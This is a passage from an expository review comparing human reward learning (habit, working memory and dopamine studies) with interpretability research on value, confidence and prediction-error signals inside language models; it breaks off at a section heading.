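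Even a habit need not begin with repeated reward. Daw and colleagues propose that a planner can train a habit. If so, the person walking to the bakery could work out the best route in advance and later follow it without thinking, although reward had never selected that route over the others.

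## How much of human reward learning is reinforcement learning

Daw and colleagues estimated the balance between model-free and model-based control by fitting a model to people's choices. Much of the evidence that people learn by reinforcement learning comes from the same method. A researcher writes down a learning rule with a few adjustable numbers, such as a learning rate. The rule gives a probability for each choice, based on what the person has chosen and earned so far. The researcher then finds the numbers that make the person's choices most probable, does the same with other rules, and compares how well the rules predict, either penalising each rule for how many adjustable numbers it has or testing it on new data.

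The winning model is only the best of those tested, and quite different processes can lead to nearly the same choices. Suppose someone plays two slot machines and tends to stay with the last one, whether or not it paid. A reinforcement learning model can fit this behaviour if it has a high learning rate for good surprises and a low one for bad surprises. The value of a machine then rises after a win and hardly falls after a loss, so the model also tends to stay. A researcher might wrongly conclude that this person learns more from wins than from losses, when in fact they learn from neither. Similarly, someone who just remembers what happened last time can look like a reinforcement learner with a very high learning rate.

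*Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* compared 13 models of mouse choices, and the best five did not differ significantly in fit. These included a reinforcement learning model and several ideal statistical observers, which estimate the most probable state of the task from the evidence. All five also included a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

A stricter test is to simulate choices from each fitted model and look for patterns in human behaviour that the model can't reproduce. This works best in a task where the candidate processes lead to different choices.

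### Repeated mistakes

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets from such a task, with 594 people in total. In the standard version, a participant sees one picture at a time, such as a cow, and presses one of three keys. The same key is always correct for the cow, and the screen shows whether the response was right. The pictures in a block appear in mixed order, 10 to 15 times each, and the next block uses new pictures.

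The number of pictures in a block varies from two to six. *Working memory*, which holds a few items in mind for a short time, is reliable with two pictures but less so with six. A reinforcement learner that stores a separate value for each combination of picture and key has no such limit. People learned almost perfectly with two pictures and more gradually with six. Earlier analyses therefore divided the learning between working memory and a slower reinforcement learning process, which was thought to take over when memory was full.

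To test this, Collins looked at people's mistakes. If key 2 is correct for the cow, the possible mistakes are keys 1 and 3. Suppose someone has pressed key 1 three times for the cow and key 3 once. If they learn from negative feedback, they should have more reason to avoid key 1, so their next mistake is more likely to be key 3. On average, people who learn this way should repeat the mistake they have made less often.

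In small blocks, people's late mistakes tended to be the ones they had made less often. In blocks of six pictures, this difference disappeared in four of the five datasets that had them. In two datasets, late mistakes in large blocks even tended to be the ones people had already made more often. People in the large blocks were still learning the correct keys, and enough random pressing to hide the difference would have made them much less accurate.

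All the models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning predicted too large a difference in blocks of six pictures, even when the reinforcement learning part ignored mistakes. Working memory still guides some choices in a large block and steers people away from recent mistakes. A part that ignores mistakes does nothing to oppose this, so something else had to be drawing people back to the wrong keys. Collins tried adding a preference for particular keys, forgetting in the reinforcement learning part, and a working memory that switched off when a block exceeded its capacity, but none of these changes reproduced the pattern.

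### A habit that ignores outcomes

The model that fitted best keeps working memory but replaces reinforcement learning with a habit-like process. This process strengthens the link between a picture and whichever key the person pressed:

Reinforcement learning: new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Habit: new strength = old strength + α × (1 − old strength)

The reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a mistake. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a starting point of one third (one correct key out of three), a single press has the following effects:

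| Process | Start | After a correct press | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Habit | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the best-fitting version of the habit process, pressing a key always strengthens the habit of pressing it, even when the key is wrong, though a mistake may strengthen it less than a correct press does. Collins's description of the process as neglecting outcomes is therefore slightly too strong.

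The working memory part stores a correct answer after a single trial, and the stored answer then fades with every trial that passes. The two parts share control of each choice:

probability of a key = w × probability from working memory + (1 − w) × probability from habit

The weight w falls once a block has more pictures than a person's memory capacity. For someone with a capacity of three pictures and a maximum weight of 0.9, w is 0.9 with two pictures and 0.45 with six. (The full model also includes random lapses and a tendency to repeat the last key press whatever the picture.)

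Neither working memory nor habit can learn a large block properly alone. Working memory forgets too much, and habit only strengthens the presses a person already makes, which are random at first. Together they can succeed, because working memory makes correct presses more common and habit then strengthens them.

Suppose a picture appears 12 times. Working memory supplies the correct key half the time, and the person guesses the rest of the time. On average, the person will press the correct key 8 times and each wrong key twice. With a learning rate of 0.1, the habit strength of the correct key rises to about 0.71, and that of each wrong key only to 0.46. The correct key ends up with the strongest habit even though habit strength is updated without using the feedback. A reinforcement learner with the same history would have values of about 0.71 for the correct key and 0.27 for each wrong key,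 so it would favour the same key.

Collins also simulated this in a simpler task with two options, one of which was rewarded more often. The habit process alone chose at chance. When it shared control with a memory of the last outcome from each option, it developed preferences much like those of a reinforcement learner. This could explain why reinforcement learning models have fitted human choices so well. Most laboratory tasks offer two options, and therefore only one possible mistake, so researchers can't check which mistakes a person prefers.

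The combination of working memory and habit resembles rejection sampling in language-model training. In both cases, one process selects behaviour by its consequences, and another learns to imitate the selected behaviour. Working memory excludes mistakes less reliably than rejection sampling does, so the habit process also learns some of them.

In the standard task the feedback is always accurate, which might give people little reason to average rewards over time. In the seventh dataset, 34 people did a version in which the correct key earned positive feedback only 92% or 77% of the time. The model combining working memory with habit also fitted this dataset best.

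The results are weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was absent. In the standard task, a model that combined reinforcement learning with the other two processes also reproduced the pattern of mistakes, though adding reinforcement learning didn't improve the fit. Collins therefore does not rule out that it made some contribution, which might be easier to see in other experiments.

### Replacing the running average

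In a larger study, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026), Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues reached a related conclusion by a different method. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people. On each trial, a participant chose one of four options and won between 1 and 100 points. The payouts drifted over time, so people had to keep learning.

The researchers first looked for the best conventional reinforcement learning model. They then replaced its equations, step by step, with small neural networks that could learn almost any function from the data. The networks were tools for describing human choices and did not learn to win points. All the models had to predict the choices of people whose data had played no part in fitting them:

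| Model | What determines the new value of a chosen option | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Best reinforcement learning model | Latest reward and old value, in a fixed equation | 60.6% |
| Same structure, flexible equation | Latest reward and old value, in any relationship | 60.8% |
| With context | The above, plus the values of the other options | 65.4% |
| With memory | Latest reward and a flexible memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
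| Unrestricted network | Anything in the person's history | 68.3% |

The second row shows most clearly why the standard model falls short. The model assumes that a single running value for each option holds everything a person has learned about its rewards. The network in this row kept that assumption but could learn any relationship between reward, old value and new value, including one in which people care less about the difference between 90 and 100 points than between 10 and 20. It gained almost nothing over the standard model, so the problem was the assumption rather than the exact equation.

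People's reactions to changing rewards support the same conclusion. Suppose one option gives 40 points and then 60, while another gives 80 and then 60. If both values start at 50 and the learning rate is 0.5, the first ends at 52.5 and the second at 62.5, so a reinforcement learner would be more inclined to choose the second option again. But when the latest reward was the same, people were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen, as if they expected it to keep rising. They also often tried all four options in turn, which the conventional model rarely did.

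The memory model calculates an option's value without using its old value or a reward prediction error. But some of its learning is still gradual, because parts of its memory slowly average past rewards and affect how strongly the next reward influences choice. Eckstein and colleagues reject the use of one slowly adjusted number per option both to remember the past and to decide what to do. They fitted one model to everybody, so some of its advantage could come from capturing differences between people as well as changes within each person.

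A neural network's memory is hard to read, even in a simplified model like this one. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model write thousands of short computer programs to predict choices. Their system kept and edited the most accurate programs, then simplified them while maintaining a minimum accuracy. They applied it to five datasets, one from people doing a four-option task like the one above and four from rats, monkeys and fruit flies.

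When the researchers removed parts of the programs for people, they found that it was enough to replace the chosen option's old value with the latest reward. The programs had at first seemed to adjust that value gradually, using a prediction error. The values of the options that a person did not choose drift gradually towards an average of recent rewards.

Suppose someone values option A at 80 and option B at 50, then chooses A and receives a reward of only 40. A reinforcement learner with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers A's value to 60 and stays with A, but a learner that overwrites the old value with the latest reward lowers it to 40 and switches to B.

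When the learning rate is 1, the standard equation overwrites the old value with the reward, since old value + 1 × (reward − old value) equals the reward. Overwriting could therefore count as an extreme form of reinforcement learning, although the learner doesn't need to predict the reward or calculate an error, because the old value cancels out.

The programs also led to the surprising prediction that the latest reward from an option should encourage a person to choose it again, but earlier rewards should encourage switching. This is because overwriting has erased the earlier rewards from the option's own value, but they still raise the average towards which the other options drift. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern when they went back to the data. The prediction is a better test than a small improvement in fit, though it is not independent of the earlier study, because the task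 was the same and several researchers worked on both.

The programs differed by species. Those for fruit flies kept gradual, error-driven learning, with a learning rate that changed over time. Those for rats in a two-step task contained model-free values, but removing these values usually made little or no difference. Kasenberg and colleagues present all the programs as candidate explanations that need new experiments, including brain recordings.

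### How far the results reach

All three analyses of human learning concern short tasks. A block of Collins's task, for example, lasts a few minutes. The participants know they are in an experiment and try to do well. Someone who, over several months, comes to prefer one route to work can't keep every journey in working memory, and these experiments do not test such slow learning.

The four-option task also favours fast learning. Each option's payouts varied around their current average with a standard deviation of only 4 points, while that average moved by about 3 points per trial. An ideal learner would therefore give the newest reward about half the weight if it chose the same option every time, and more than 90% if it returned to an option after a long absence. Overwriting is not far from this ideal. Overwriting would work badly for choosing between two restaurants where a good meal is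 60% likely at one and 50% likely at the other, because a single bad evening would erase everything learned from earlier visits.

*Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* (Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that people assign value to things automatically. Participants chose between two coloured shapes for coins that were later worth money. Only colour affected the chance of a coin. Each colour appeared on a random side, and participants had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this.

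The clearest evidence came from trials that offered two colours different from those on the previous trial, so the previous result could not help people choose. People were still about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the same side again if it had just brought a coin than if it had not. The same kind of learning appeared over three days of practice, and also when side was relevant and colour irrelevant.

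Deliberate use of memory probably doesn't explain the effect, because these people knew that the side didn't matter, and those with a smaller working memory capacity were more affected. A habit that ignores outcomes could not produce the difference between rewarded and unrewarded trials, although a habit that changes less after a failure might produce part of it. The effect is small but hard to explain without some automatic learning from reward.

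### Reconciling the results with dopamine

None of these studies measured dopamine. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2025) did, using a version of Collins's task with two to five pictures. Brain scans of the 100 participants estimated how quickly each person's striatum produced dopamine. In separate sessions, they took a placebo, 20 mg of methylphenidate (which slows the removal of dopamine from synapses) and 400 mg of sulpiride (which blocks D2 receptors).

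People who produced dopamine faster were more accurate. Methylphenidate improved accuracy, and sulpiride reduced it. In the fitted model, faster dopamine production was associated with greater reliance on working memory, and methylphenidate sped up the slower learning process in people who produced dopamine quickly. This last effect did not survive correction for multiple tests. The model also assumed that the slower process was reinforcement learning, so it could not distinguish reinforcement learning from Collins's habit. But the experiment shows that a link between dopamine and successful learning need not involve slow reinforcement learning, because dopamine can also affect working memory.

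After the task, the participants took a surprise test in which they saw pairs of pictures from earlier blocks and picked the one that had brought more reward. They did better than chance, and the larger the difference in reward, the better they did. Working memory could hardly have held this information for so long. Habit might have helped, since the pictures people had learned well had also brought more reward, but the simpler explanation is that people store some record of reward that they rarely need during the task.

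Collins considers three ways of reconciling the behaviour with the evidence that dopamine carries a prediction error:

- The striatum may learn from reward using information that working memory and other deliberate processes supply, while habits form through connections within the cortex.
- Model-free value learning may take place in the striatum but have little influence on choices in tasks like these.
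- The brain's reinforcement learning circuits may themselves produce the fast, limited learning that the model attributes to working memory. Collins thinks this unlikely, because later surprise tests reveal a slower record of reward.

The second explanation fits the automatic learning that Ben-Artzi and colleagues found, which had a small effect that was visible only when useful information did not mask it. It also fits the differences between the mouse and human experiments. Mice in dopamine studies often learn over hundreds of trials and can't be told the rules, whereas the human participants received instructions and could hold several answers in mind.

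Dopamine may also contribute to the habit process. The action prediction error that Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice strengthens repeated responses regardless of reward, much as Collins's model requires. Silencing the tail of the striatum, which receives this signal, had no significant effect on choices early in training, but the effect grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65% of the time. This order is expected if another process has to make the correct response common before repetition can take over. In Collins's model that other process is working memory, but in the mice the leading candidate is learning from reward prediction errors.

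A good fit between a reinforcement learning model and human choices is therefore weak evidence that humans and language models share a learning signal.

### Goals as a source of reward

The experiments so far used points, coins or the word "correct" as rewards without examining why these are rewarding. Food satisfies a bodily need, and money gets its value from what it can buy. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2026) study a third kind of reward, an outcome that is valuable only because it meets a person's current goal. For example, a chess player is pleased to get a knight to a particular square, although doing so satisfies no bodily need and the square can't be exchanged for anything.

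Participants learned the correct key for each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct response earned a point. In others, each trial began with two abstract images, one labelled as the goal and the other as the non-goal. A correct response brought up the goal image, and a mistake brought up the other. The images had no value beforehand, so they could guide learning only if people treated them as success and failure. People learned from them, but less well than from points. Even when the goal image stayed the same throughout a block, accuracy was roughly 3 to 10 percentage points lower.

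In the first experiment, 54 people completed blocks with one, two, three or four pairs of images. Only one pair mattered on any trial, and the screen showed it at the start, so nobody had to remember the whole set. The more pairs a block contained, the worse people learned the keys, but they recognised the goal image equally well however many pairs there were. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people used working memory to keep track of all the goals, which left less of it for learning.

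Having more images might also have made people confuse them. The second experiment, with 51 people, therefore kept the number of images the same and changed only the rule that determined which were goals. Each block had eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in, and four of them were goals. In some blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals. For example, every filled figure might be a goal. In others, people had to consider all three features, as when the goals were a filled orange diamond, a filled green circle, an empty green diamond and an empty orange circle.

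People learned the keys better when the goals followed the simple rule, by roughly 3 to 13 percentage points. They also recognised those goals better, but the learning advantage remained after the researchers accounted for recognition errors. Molinaro and Collins propose that people replace a list of successful outcomes with a short rule, move it into long-term memory and then apply it with little effort, a process they call *reward function compression*. In another of their experiments, where the goal images stayed the same across blocks, people eventually learned from the images about as efficiently as from points. They also came to prefer images that had meant nothing to them at first.

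People who responded faster to goal images also tended to learn better, as one would expect if judging success had become less effortful. This is only a correlation, and better learning could instead make people expect success and respond faster. The researchers don't yet have a model of how people find the short rule. The work also doesn't show that people learn the keys themselves by textbook reinforcement learning, because the fitted model includes a habit that outcomes don't affect, and its reward-driven part probably captures some working memory too.

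In the terms used for language models, these people were applying a reward function as well as learning from the reward. They had to judge success with the same limited memory they needed for learning. In RLVR, the developer's test judges answers without using any of the model's capacity, however many kinds of answer the test accepts.

Participants could learn from the abstract images only if they adopted the assigned goal. If a participant decided to aim for the other image instead, the same outcome would count as a failure and the learning should reverse. A language model that adopted a different goal during training could write different answers, but the grader would still score them by the developer's rule. This difference is not simply that people choose their goals and language models have theirs imposed, because the experimenters chose the goals here. Molinaro and Collins leave self-chosen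 goals to future research. Some human rewards, such as food for a hungry person, also depend on a rule that nobody chose.

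## Value and prediction-error signals inside language models

Even when a reinforcement learning model fits a person's choices well, a different mechanism could have produced them, and brain recordings cover only part of the brain at a time. Language models are easier to examine because a researcher can record every activation, change any of them and rerun the same prompt. Several groups have used this access to look for value and prediction-error signals.

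Most of them study the *residual stream*, a list of numbers that the model keeps for each token. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its own output to it. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, the list has 8,192 entries.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

A *probe* is a small predictor that researchers train to read a quantity off a model's activations. For example, a researcher can collect activations from French and German texts and train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe also works on new texts, the activations carry information about the language of a text.

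A model may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. One way to test this is *steering*, in which a researcher adds a chosen pattern to the activations and checks whether the output changes. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied steering to games. Probes could read information about the opponent from the model's activations, but pushing the activations towards a different opponent had only a weak effect on the model's moves.

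The best activation pattern for measuring a quantity may be a poor one for changing it. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work on truthful answers in which the pattern used by a trained classifier steered the model less well than the difference between average activations.

*Ablation* sets chosen activations to zero, much as a lesion removes part of a rat's brain. If an ability disappears, the model needed those activations, but they may not hold the information that the ability uses. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that altering a handful of neurons can severely impair a model's language abilities, so a large drop on one test may reflect general damage.

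*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* uses a stricter control. The researchers suppressed part of the activity of a few neurons. For comparison, they suppressed other neurons until the model's general text prediction got worse by the same amount. Suppressing the original neurons harmed grammar more, while suppressing the comparison neurons did more harm on tests unrelated to grammar, so general damage can't easily explain the results.

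Single entries in the residual stream are often hard to interpret because one entry can help represent several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use *sparse autoencoders*, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes as breaking dense activations down into sparse features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature represents one thing, such as French text or an unexpected reward.

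### Prediction errors during learning within a prompt

A language model can learn from earlier attempts recorded in its prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Unlike in reward training, the reward appears as words or numbers in the model's input.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a written game based on the two-step task. Going left led to an apple and going right led to an orange. A second choice between left and right then earned points, and the prompt included every past choice and its result. In the basic version of the game, the same choices always led to the same places and points. The model often found the best route within 30 rounds, the first seven of which used random choices. A version of the model with 8 billion parameters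 stayed near chance.

The researchers fitted three simple learners to the large model's choices. *Q-learning*, which stores a value for each action in each situation and corrects it with TD errors, fitted somewhat better than a learner that ignored later rewards and far better than one that repeated common choices. None of the three was a planner, and because the task had no rare transitions, a planner could have made much the same choices. The behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model learned from TD errors.

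To look for the errors themselves, the group trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 layers. One feature in layer 34 had a correlation of 0.58 with the fitted Q-learner's TD errors, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The feature also jumped when the points or routes changed unexpectedly mid-game. Each autoencoder had a few dozen active features, so this was the best match out of perhaps a few thousand. The researchers also averaged the Q-learner's errors over the last four moves because this gave a good fit, so some of the agreement may come from tuning.

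They then set the TD feature to zero before each choice. The model did worse at the game, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. When they instead zeroed the feature least correlated with TD error in the same layer, the choices did not become less like Q-learning. Holding the TD feature at a strongly negative level also weakened the match between later activations and both values and TD errors, as one would expect if the model used the feature to update its estimates.

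An autoencoder never reconstructs activations perfectly, so replacing them with its reconstruction can itself impair the model. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) corrects for this by adding the reconstruction error back. In Demircan and colleagues' experiment, the comparison with another feature helps because this error should have affected both ablations equally. But a feature with almost no relation to TD error might also matter little for anything else in the game, so ablating the TD feature may still have impaired the model more generally.

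The group found similar features in two other tasks:

| Task | Rewards in the prompt | Correlation of the altered features with TD error | Effect of setting them to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step game | Yes | 0.58 | Worse play, less like Q-learning |
| Predicting a Q-learner's moves on a 5 × 5 grid | Yes | At least 0.75 | Worse predictions |
| Predicting the next word in a sequence | No | Up to 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

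In the word task, 15 words formed a hidden network of three clusters. Each word was followed at random by one of its four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy was 25%. There was no reward, and the TD errors were errors in predicting which words would come later in the sequence. They correlated with the model's features much more strongly than a measure of how surprising each word was, which reached a correlation of at most 0.18.

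This result strengthens one part of the comparison with dopamine, since some dopamine neurons also respond to errors in predicting neutral events, but it weakens the idea that these features are specifically about reward. The grid task also casts doubt on that idea, because swapping the plus and minus signs on the points harmed the model's predictions less than removing the points. The model may partly have used the points as clues to the next move, whether they were good or bad.

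Demircan and colleagues call for replications in other language models and with more general autoencoders. Sun, Lu and colleagues extend the general approach to three smaller models in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026). They grouped autoencoder features by the tasks that activated them, and altering a group changed the output in ways that fitted the group's assigned function. These groups are much broader than a TD error, so the results support the method more than they support Demircan and colleagues' particular finding.

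### The "sparse reward subsystem"

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value signals in models solving problems, mostly Qwen 2.5 models already trained with RLVR. These models received no points while they worked.

Their value probe is a two-layer network that reads the residual stream at one layer and estimates the value at every token as the model writes an answer. The final reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training adjusts the probe to reduce its squared TD errors. With a discount factor of 0.99999, the value is almost exactly the probability that the answer will be right.

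In this procedure, TD errors update only the probe, while the language model's weights stay fixed. Training the probe is therefore not evidence that the model learns from TD errors, just as training a critic in PPO would not be.

The researchers tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They measured its success by the *AUC*, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will get right than to a random question it will get wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

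Xu and colleagues then pruned the probe by adding up the sizes of its weights on each entry in the residual stream and removing the entries with the smallest totals. The AUC hardly fell even when fewer than 1% of the entries remained. They call the remaining entries *value neurons*. These tended to be the same for probes on different sets of problems.

Pruning shows that a few entries are enough to make the prediction. Other small sets might do equally well, and the prediction may be fairly simple. A probe trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on an easier set had an AUC of 0.692, compared with 0.661 for question length alone and 0.640 for the model's stated confidence. At the end of an answer, when the activations can reflect all the reasoning, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

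The most striking result came from ablation. In a 7-billion-parameter model that normally solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the group zeroed 1% of the entries in a single layer:

| Layer | Accuracy without the value neurons | Accuracy without random entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

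The model clearly depends on these entries, but an accuracy of 1.2% suggests that the damage went beyond a loss of value to something more basic. A student who couldn't tell whether they were on the right track might give up too soon or fail to check an answer, but would still get many easy questions right.

The probe may have picked out the unusually large activations found in many language models, known as *massive activations*. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) found that they reappeared even when researchers gave the model a separate channel for its answer, which suggests that they serve some function. If so, removing them could harm the model regardless of what they represent.

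In a revised version of their paper, Xu and colleagues tested this in layer 2. Zeroing massive activations hardly changed accuracy on MATH500. The most harmful of four such controls lowered it by 9.4 percentage points, while zeroing the value neurons lowered it by 38.2. Large activations are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though Xu and colleagues did not match their controls for overall damage to text prediction, as the grammar study did.

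Accuracy fell less where the model mainly had to recall facts. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it fell from 82.2% to 66.2%. The damaged part of the model may therefore have a role more specific to reasoning, but general damage could produce the same difference, because a long calculation gives a damaged model many more chances to go wrong than a short factual answer does.

The revised version lists large activations and the probe's stability across sampled answers as possible confounds. Stability matters because the same model can solve a problem once and fail it the next time, so a probe trained on another set of answers might pick out different entries. The same passage includes an acknowledgement to Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication but does not give its results.

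### From value to "dopamine neurons"

In the first version of the paper, the researchers looked for prediction errors in problems where the value probe had been badly wrong, either starting with a low estimate before a success or a high estimate before a failure. In each layer, they selected 50 entries that tended to rise in the first case and fall in the second, and called them *dopamine neurons*. One entry in layer 5 spiked when the model reached a key step and dipped when it made a mistake.

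The spikes and dips moved when the group zeroed the 20% of entries in earlier layers that mattered most to the value probe, but zeroing a random 20% had little effect. Zeroing just 1% of the value neurons in a single layer had already ruined a smaller model's performance at mathematics, so zeroing the chosen 20% probably changed many other signals too.

The first version acknowledged that its evidence for dopamine neurons came mainly from individual cases. The revised version adds a second probe to predict the TD error for each paragraph of an answer from the average activations over that paragraph. This average is meant as an analogue of a neuron's firing rate over a short period.

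Suppose the value estimates at the ends of four paragraphs are 0.40, 0.45, 0.85 and 0.80. The TD errors between them are about 0.05, 0.40 and −0.05. The researchers kept only errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, so they would have kept only the 0.40.

With this filter, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual errors was 0.281 across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. With a threshold of 0.1, it fell to 0.152. The filter also excludes cases with little or no error, which matter most for the comparison with dopamine. The monkey recordings were convincing partly because the neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward. An analysis restricted to large errors provides little evidence about whether the model's entries also stay inactive when nothing unexpected happens.

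A correlation of this size could also arise without any error signal. Suppose value estimates in neighbouring paragraphs vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8. An entry that carried only the current value would then correlate with the change in value at

√((1 − 0.8) / 2) ≈ 0.32

This happens because a high value is more likely just after a rise. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to look at what happens after the rise. If value jumps from 0.4 to 0.9 and stays there, a value signal should stay high, while an error signal should return to its usual level. The entry in layer 5 did return to its usual level after its spike, but that is only one entry in a few selected answers.

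The second probe still improved accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, from 90.7% to 94.4%, when the group used it to choose between possible reasoning steps in another model. The activations therefore contain information about progress that can improve the answer. But a search program used that information in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether the model uses it unaided.

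The paper's claims also changed. The first version described a reward subsystem analogous to the brain's, with dopamine neurons that encode reward prediction errors. The revised version describes these "neurons" as entries in the residual stream chosen by a trained probe, and says the analogy guides future experiments "without establishing a biological correspondence". The revised description fits the evidence better. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that some individual units are as useful as autoencoder features for tracing a model's computation, but those units were inside layers, not in the residual stream.

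### Confidence and the choice to continue

If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, expected reward equals confidence in the answer. Any network that is good at estimating its chance of being right will therefore seem to contain a value signal. Two later studies show that language models use a signal of this kind while they work.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) derived a direction in the activations of Qwen3-8B that they call the value axis. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a model had to discover a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, and each attempt earned +1 or −1. If the rule was to include a dash, for example, they took a sentence written after the model had found the rule and subtracted the average activations before the dash from those after it.

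Words after the dash also come later in the sentence, so position might explain part of the difference. Position doesn't explain a later result, in which working code scored higher on the axis than the same code with its lines shuffled. On competition mathematics problems, the score dropped just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed course. Steering towards high value made this *backtracking* less common and the model more likely to call its answer correct. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

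*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in three 32-billion-parameter models. The models proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, though about 87% of their attempts contained only one distinct answer. The researchers had the models rate their confidence after each proposal and compared the activations for high and low ratings. Adding the resulting pattern after a proposal reduced the number of further proposals by about four and shortened the response by about 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

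A pattern based on confidence changed the model's backtracking, but a pattern based on whether the model was about to stop had comparatively little effect on its stated confidence. The confidence pattern therefore does more than reflect the decision to stop.

These signals change later choices within a prompt, but so far only choices about whether to continue. Jiang and colleagues also tried to make the model prefer one of several listed words by raising that word's value while the model read the list, but the model didn't choose it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable an option is. Raising an option's stored value in a Q-learner would have affected its choice.

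### Before and after reward training

At least some of these signals appear without reward training. Demircan and colleagues attribute the TD-like features in Llama to next-token prediction, because learning to predict text can include learning to predict how a game will continue.

Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons in a Qwen base model with those in two models trained from it with RLVR. When the probes kept 1% of the entries, the base model shared about 44% of its value neurons with each trained model, compared with 1% by chance. The two trained models shared only about 38% with each other. Reward training therefore didn't create the overlap. These figures show where the information is, but not whether training makes it stronger.

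Training can change what a model associates with success. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimization to make 50 models prefer particular words. The preferred word then had the highest score on the value axis in 36.2% of tests, up from 21%. When the models had to use that word in the names of functions and variables, they also wrote fewer explanatory comments, as they did when steered towards high value. But supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, also raised scores on the axis for the kind of material used in training. A stronger signal after RLVR would therefore not be enough to show that reward caused the increase.

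### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could distinguish expected reward from confidence by training copies of one base model with graders that reward different things. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes suitable training runs. Rewarding correct answers raised a Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 24.6 points, but random rewards also raised it by 15.8, and rewarding only incorrect answers raised it by 21.2.

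In the last case, the model gets better at an activity that its grader doesn't reward. Suppose it has a 90% chance of answering question A correctly and a 20% chance for question B, and every wrong answer earns 1. Its expected reward is 0.1 for A and 0.8 for B, so a confidence signal should be higher for A and an expected-reward signal should be higher for B. The researchers would have to train the probe before the reward training, because a probe trained afterwards could turn confidence into expected reward by reversing its sign. The copy trained on random rewards would show how much the signal changes when reward doesn't depend on the answer.

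A prediction-error signal must also drive learning. Researchers could test this with a written version of the blocking experiments. In the prompt, a red lamp always comes before 10 points. Later, a blue lamp lights up with the red one, and the same 10 points follow. If the model shows blocking, it should learn little about the blue lamp. The researchers would then raise the TD feature when the points arrive, and afterwards have the model choose between the blue lamp and an unfamiliar one.

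If the feature acts as a prediction error, the model should now favour blue. If it only raises confidence, the model should commit more readily to whatever it was already going to choose, and if the intervention only causes general damage, the model should choose worse for every lamp. Control interventions that harm text prediction as much would help rule out damage. This test would parallel the experiment in which stimulating dopamine neurons let rats learn about a redundant cue.

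Even a model that passed this test would carry nothing over to a new prompt, because its weights would not have changed. Dopamine is thought to change synapses, so the closest test would take place during training. A researcher could raise the supposed error signal while the training program calculates an update, keeping the answer and its score the same. If the signal acts as dopamine is thought to, raising it should make that answer more likely in response to later prompts, as a larger advantage does.

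Under GRPO, there is no particular reason to expect value information inside the language model to affect the advantage, which is calculated only from the grader's scores. Changing an activation still alters the gradient. An effect on the learning signal is more plausible under PPO when the critic shares a network with the language model. The critic then calculates its values from the same activations, so value information in them can affect the TD errors used to update the model's weights.

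## Language models in human decision tasks

Psychologists' decision tasks are easy to write out as text, so researchers can give them to language models and compare the answers with people's. When the answers match, the reason is often unclear, because different processes can produce the same choices, as the studies of human learning showed, and because a model's training text describes many of these experiments, including how people behaved in them.

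### Why human-like answers are ambiguous

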